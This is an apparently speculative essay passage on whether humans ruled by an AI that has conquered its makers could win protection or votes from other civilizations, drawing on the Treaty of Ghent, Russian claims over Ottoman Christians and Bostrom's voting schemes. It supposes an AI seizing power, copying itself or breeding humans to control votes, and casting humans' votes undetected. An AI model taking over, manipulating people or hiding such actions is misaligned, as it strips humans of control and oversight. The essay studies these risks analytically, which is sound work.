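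In *On Borderlands*, Hämäläinen and Truett (2011) complain that many histories of these regions still center on states, as if everything led from empires to nations. They point out that imperial and national plans often failed across vast parts of America, where the future was far from certain. Their objection makes the comparison less encouraging for humans under an AI. If Native peoples owed much of their position to their own land, numbers and weapons, imperial rivalry only added to their existing strength, which subjugated humans would lack.

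Most humans would also be poorly placed to have any standing, because they would live far behind the AI's border, whereas native peoples lived in the contested zones. If defence were much easier than attack, the two powers might settle that border soon after they met, and any rivalry could be over before people 100 million light-years away had heard about it.

### What Britain obtained for its allies at Ghent

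Native peoples fought on the British side against the United States in the War of 1812. Peace talks began at Ghent in August 1814 with no Native delegates present. The British negotiators demanded, as a condition of peace, a permanent Native territory between the United States and Canada to serve as a barrier. They proposed a boundary based on a 1795 treaty between the United States and several tribes. Neither Britain nor the United States would be allowed to buy land inside the territory.

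The barrier was meant to serve Britain. One of its negotiators, Henry Goulburn, told his American counterpart John Quincy Adams that its main purpose was to protect Canada. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, disliked the ban on buying land, partly because the Americans might need to take land from the tribes as a punishment.

The Americans replied that the tribes lived inside the United States, so a treaty with Britain about their land would give away American sovereignty. They added that the tribes had not authorized Britain to negotiate for them, and that Britain had made no provision for Native peoples in its peace treaties of 1763 and 1783. The British answered that the United States had already treated the tribes as independent nations by signing treaties with them, but the Americans did not accept this. A ruling AI could likewise sign agreements with its humans and still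 deny that other civilizations had any say in how it treated them.

Both sides wanted the tribes' help while the war lasted. In July 1814 the United States signed a treaty with the Wyandots, Delawares, Shawnees, Senecas and Miamis, who agreed to help it against Britain and to accept no other protector. But British ministers wanted peace, and they feared that breaking off talks over territory would unite Americans behind the war. In October they dropped the barrier and made a weaker article their final demand. The Americans accepted it within a week because it left them free to deal with the tribes as they chose.

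In the resulting Article IX, reproduced in Infoplease's *Treaty of Ghent*, the United States promised to end its wars with the tribes and restore the "possessions, rights, and privileges" they had held in 1811, provided that the tribes also stopped fighting. Unlike the original demand, the article set no boundary.

According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Fort Jackson*, the article should have cancelled the Creeks' surrender of land, but Jackson objected that returning it would make the country less secure, and the United States ignored the requirement. The National Park Service's *War's End* adds that Britain showed little interest in enforcing the article. A history on Oxford University Press's blog counts Native Americans among the real losers at Ghent, because Britain wanted to avoid another confrontation and so left the United States free to turn on them.

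The Cherokees, who had fought alongside Jackson, protested directly to the United States that some of the land the Creeks had ceded was theirs. They recovered four million acres in March 1816, although Jackson pressed them into giving up much of it later that year. Even so, they had briefly gained more by being useful to the stronger power than the Creeks did from Britain's treaty.

Humans would bring less to such a conference than Britain's allies did, because they would not have fought for their patron. But a ruling AI might have much less reason to break its promise than the United States did. American settlers wanted the land that Native peoples lived on, while the AI might give up only a billionth of its resources by keeping a similar promise.

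### Russia and the Ottoman Christians

For generations, Russia claimed a right to protect a foreign ruler's subjects, and mostly used the claim for its own purposes. In 1774, after losing a war to Russia, the Ottoman sultan promised to protect the Christian religion in his empire and to let Russian envoys speak on behalf of a new church in Constantinople. Russian governments later read these promises as a general right to protect the empire's millions of Orthodox Christians. In 1853 Russia demanded that the sultan confirm such a right. He refused, and Russian troops occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, two Ottoman-ruled principalities that later formed Romania.

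In the Crimean War that followed, Britain and France joined the sultan's side because they feared Russian expansion. The sultan issued a decree in 1856 promising Christians equal treatment. In the peace treaty that year, the powers agreed that the decree gave them no right to interfere between him and his subjects.

Many Russians cared about their fellow Orthodox Christians, but their government's support varied with its other interests. In 1770 it encouraged a Greek revolt with a small force and then withdrew, leaving the Greeks to face Ottoman reprisals. In 1833 it sent troops to defend the sultan against the governor of Egypt, because it preferred a weak neighbour to a strong new one. Bulgaria gained self-rule after Russia defeated the Ottomans in 1878. When Bulgaria united with the neighbouring province of Eastern Rumelia in 1885, Russia opposed the union because it no longer trusted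 the Bulgarian prince, and pro-Russian officers kidnapped him the next year.

A patron might similarly champion the humans when it wanted territory from the ruling AI, and abandon them when it wanted the AI's help. But Russia could reach the people it claimed to protect, who lived near its borders or along nearby coasts. Many shared its religion, and some could rebel without its help. The Ottoman Empire was also losing territory to its neighbours, and its weakness helped several Christian peoples win independence. An outside power would have no such ties to humans, and a ruling AI behind a secure border would be much harder to pressure.

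### Who would count as Earth's civilization

Humans with nothing to offer might still have standing by right if powerful civilizations shared rules that recognized them. Bostrom lists several ways such civilizations might divide votes. Each person, country or civilization could get one vote, or votes could be allotted in proportion to energy or computing operations. Civilizations that are older or more powerful, or that have certain kinds of preferences, might also get more votes. He doesn't choose among these schemes, and he warns newcomers against insisting on the one they find fairest.

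If each civilization had one vote, humans and their AI might both claim Earth's vote. Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as an entity that respects the shared norms as it becomes more capable and eventually reaches technological maturity. Subjugated humans would never reach that stage, so the AI would fit his description better. But he also distinguishes a superintelligent civilization that humanity might develop into from independent AIs that humanity might produce. A ruling AI would be the second kind. Other civilizations could reasonably regard it as a separate power that had conquered its makers, and give the humans their own vote.

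Human governments have faced a similar choice after conquests. They usually deal with whoever controls the territory, but not always. After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, the United States refused to recognize the annexation for half a century and let diplomats from the three countries keep working there. This didn't free the three countries, but it helped preserve a claim to independence that they could use when Soviet power collapsed. Governments also grant recognition for less admirable reasons. After Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, the movement and its later allies kept the country's seat at the United Nations through the 1980s, largely because other governments opposed Vietnam. Powers that distrusted a ruling AI might recognize its humans for a similar reason. Unlike the Baltic countries, however, humans would probably have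 no representatives living outside their ruler's control.

One vote per person would favour humans only if the AI's copies didn't count as people, since otherwise the AI could copy itself until it had a majority. Even if copies didn't count, the AI could breed more humans and tell them how to vote.

If votes were proportional to energy, humans living on a billionth of the AI's resources would get about a billionth as many votes as the AI, and they would probably get very few if votes were proportional to computing. Seniority would hardly help, because our species is only about 300,000 years older than any AI it could build now, which after 200 million years would make humanity about 0.15 percent older than its ruler. Humans might have a better claim based on their preferences, since Bostrom thinks other powers could welcome newcomers who are easy to satisfy, as he believes humans are.

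Any vote by the humans would also have to pass through the AI's territory. Unless they had a representative on the other side of the border, the AI could cast the vote in their place, and nobody on that side could tell.

### Protection without freedom

Even if another civilization got everything it asked for on humans' behalf, humans might still have no power. If it asked only for their survival, the AI could comply by keeping a small colony in a shelter. A more ambitious civilization might obtain a few stars for humans near the border, or take them into its own space. Humans would then be safer from the AI, but the civilization protecting them would control the routes in and out.

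The patron would also have its own idea of what was good for humans. It might remove their aggression, fix the size of their population, or preserve their culture as it was at the takeover because it had given something up to save that culture. Even a patron that tried to respect humans' wishes would have a strong reason to stop them from building another AI, since they had lost control of the last one. To enforce this, it would have to monitor their research and computers. It might also forbid weapons that could endanger its peace with the ruling AI. Each of these rules could be sensible, but together they might leave humans with little power beyond local matters.

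The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. Humans under a generous patron civilization could live very well, but they would have no protection of their own if its government changed or if it decided it needed the AI's friendship more.

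Humans would be more secure if the patron also gave them ways to protect themselves, such as ships, their own copies of historical records and the right to deal with other civilizations. Land that both powers wanted to keep as a buffer would help too. A cautious patron might refuse, because the humans could then bargain with other civilizations against it.

Several protectors might be safer than one because humans could appeal to one against another, but only while the protectors disagreed. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made Kraków a free city under their joint protection. After an uprising there in 1846, Austria annexed the city with the consent of the other two.
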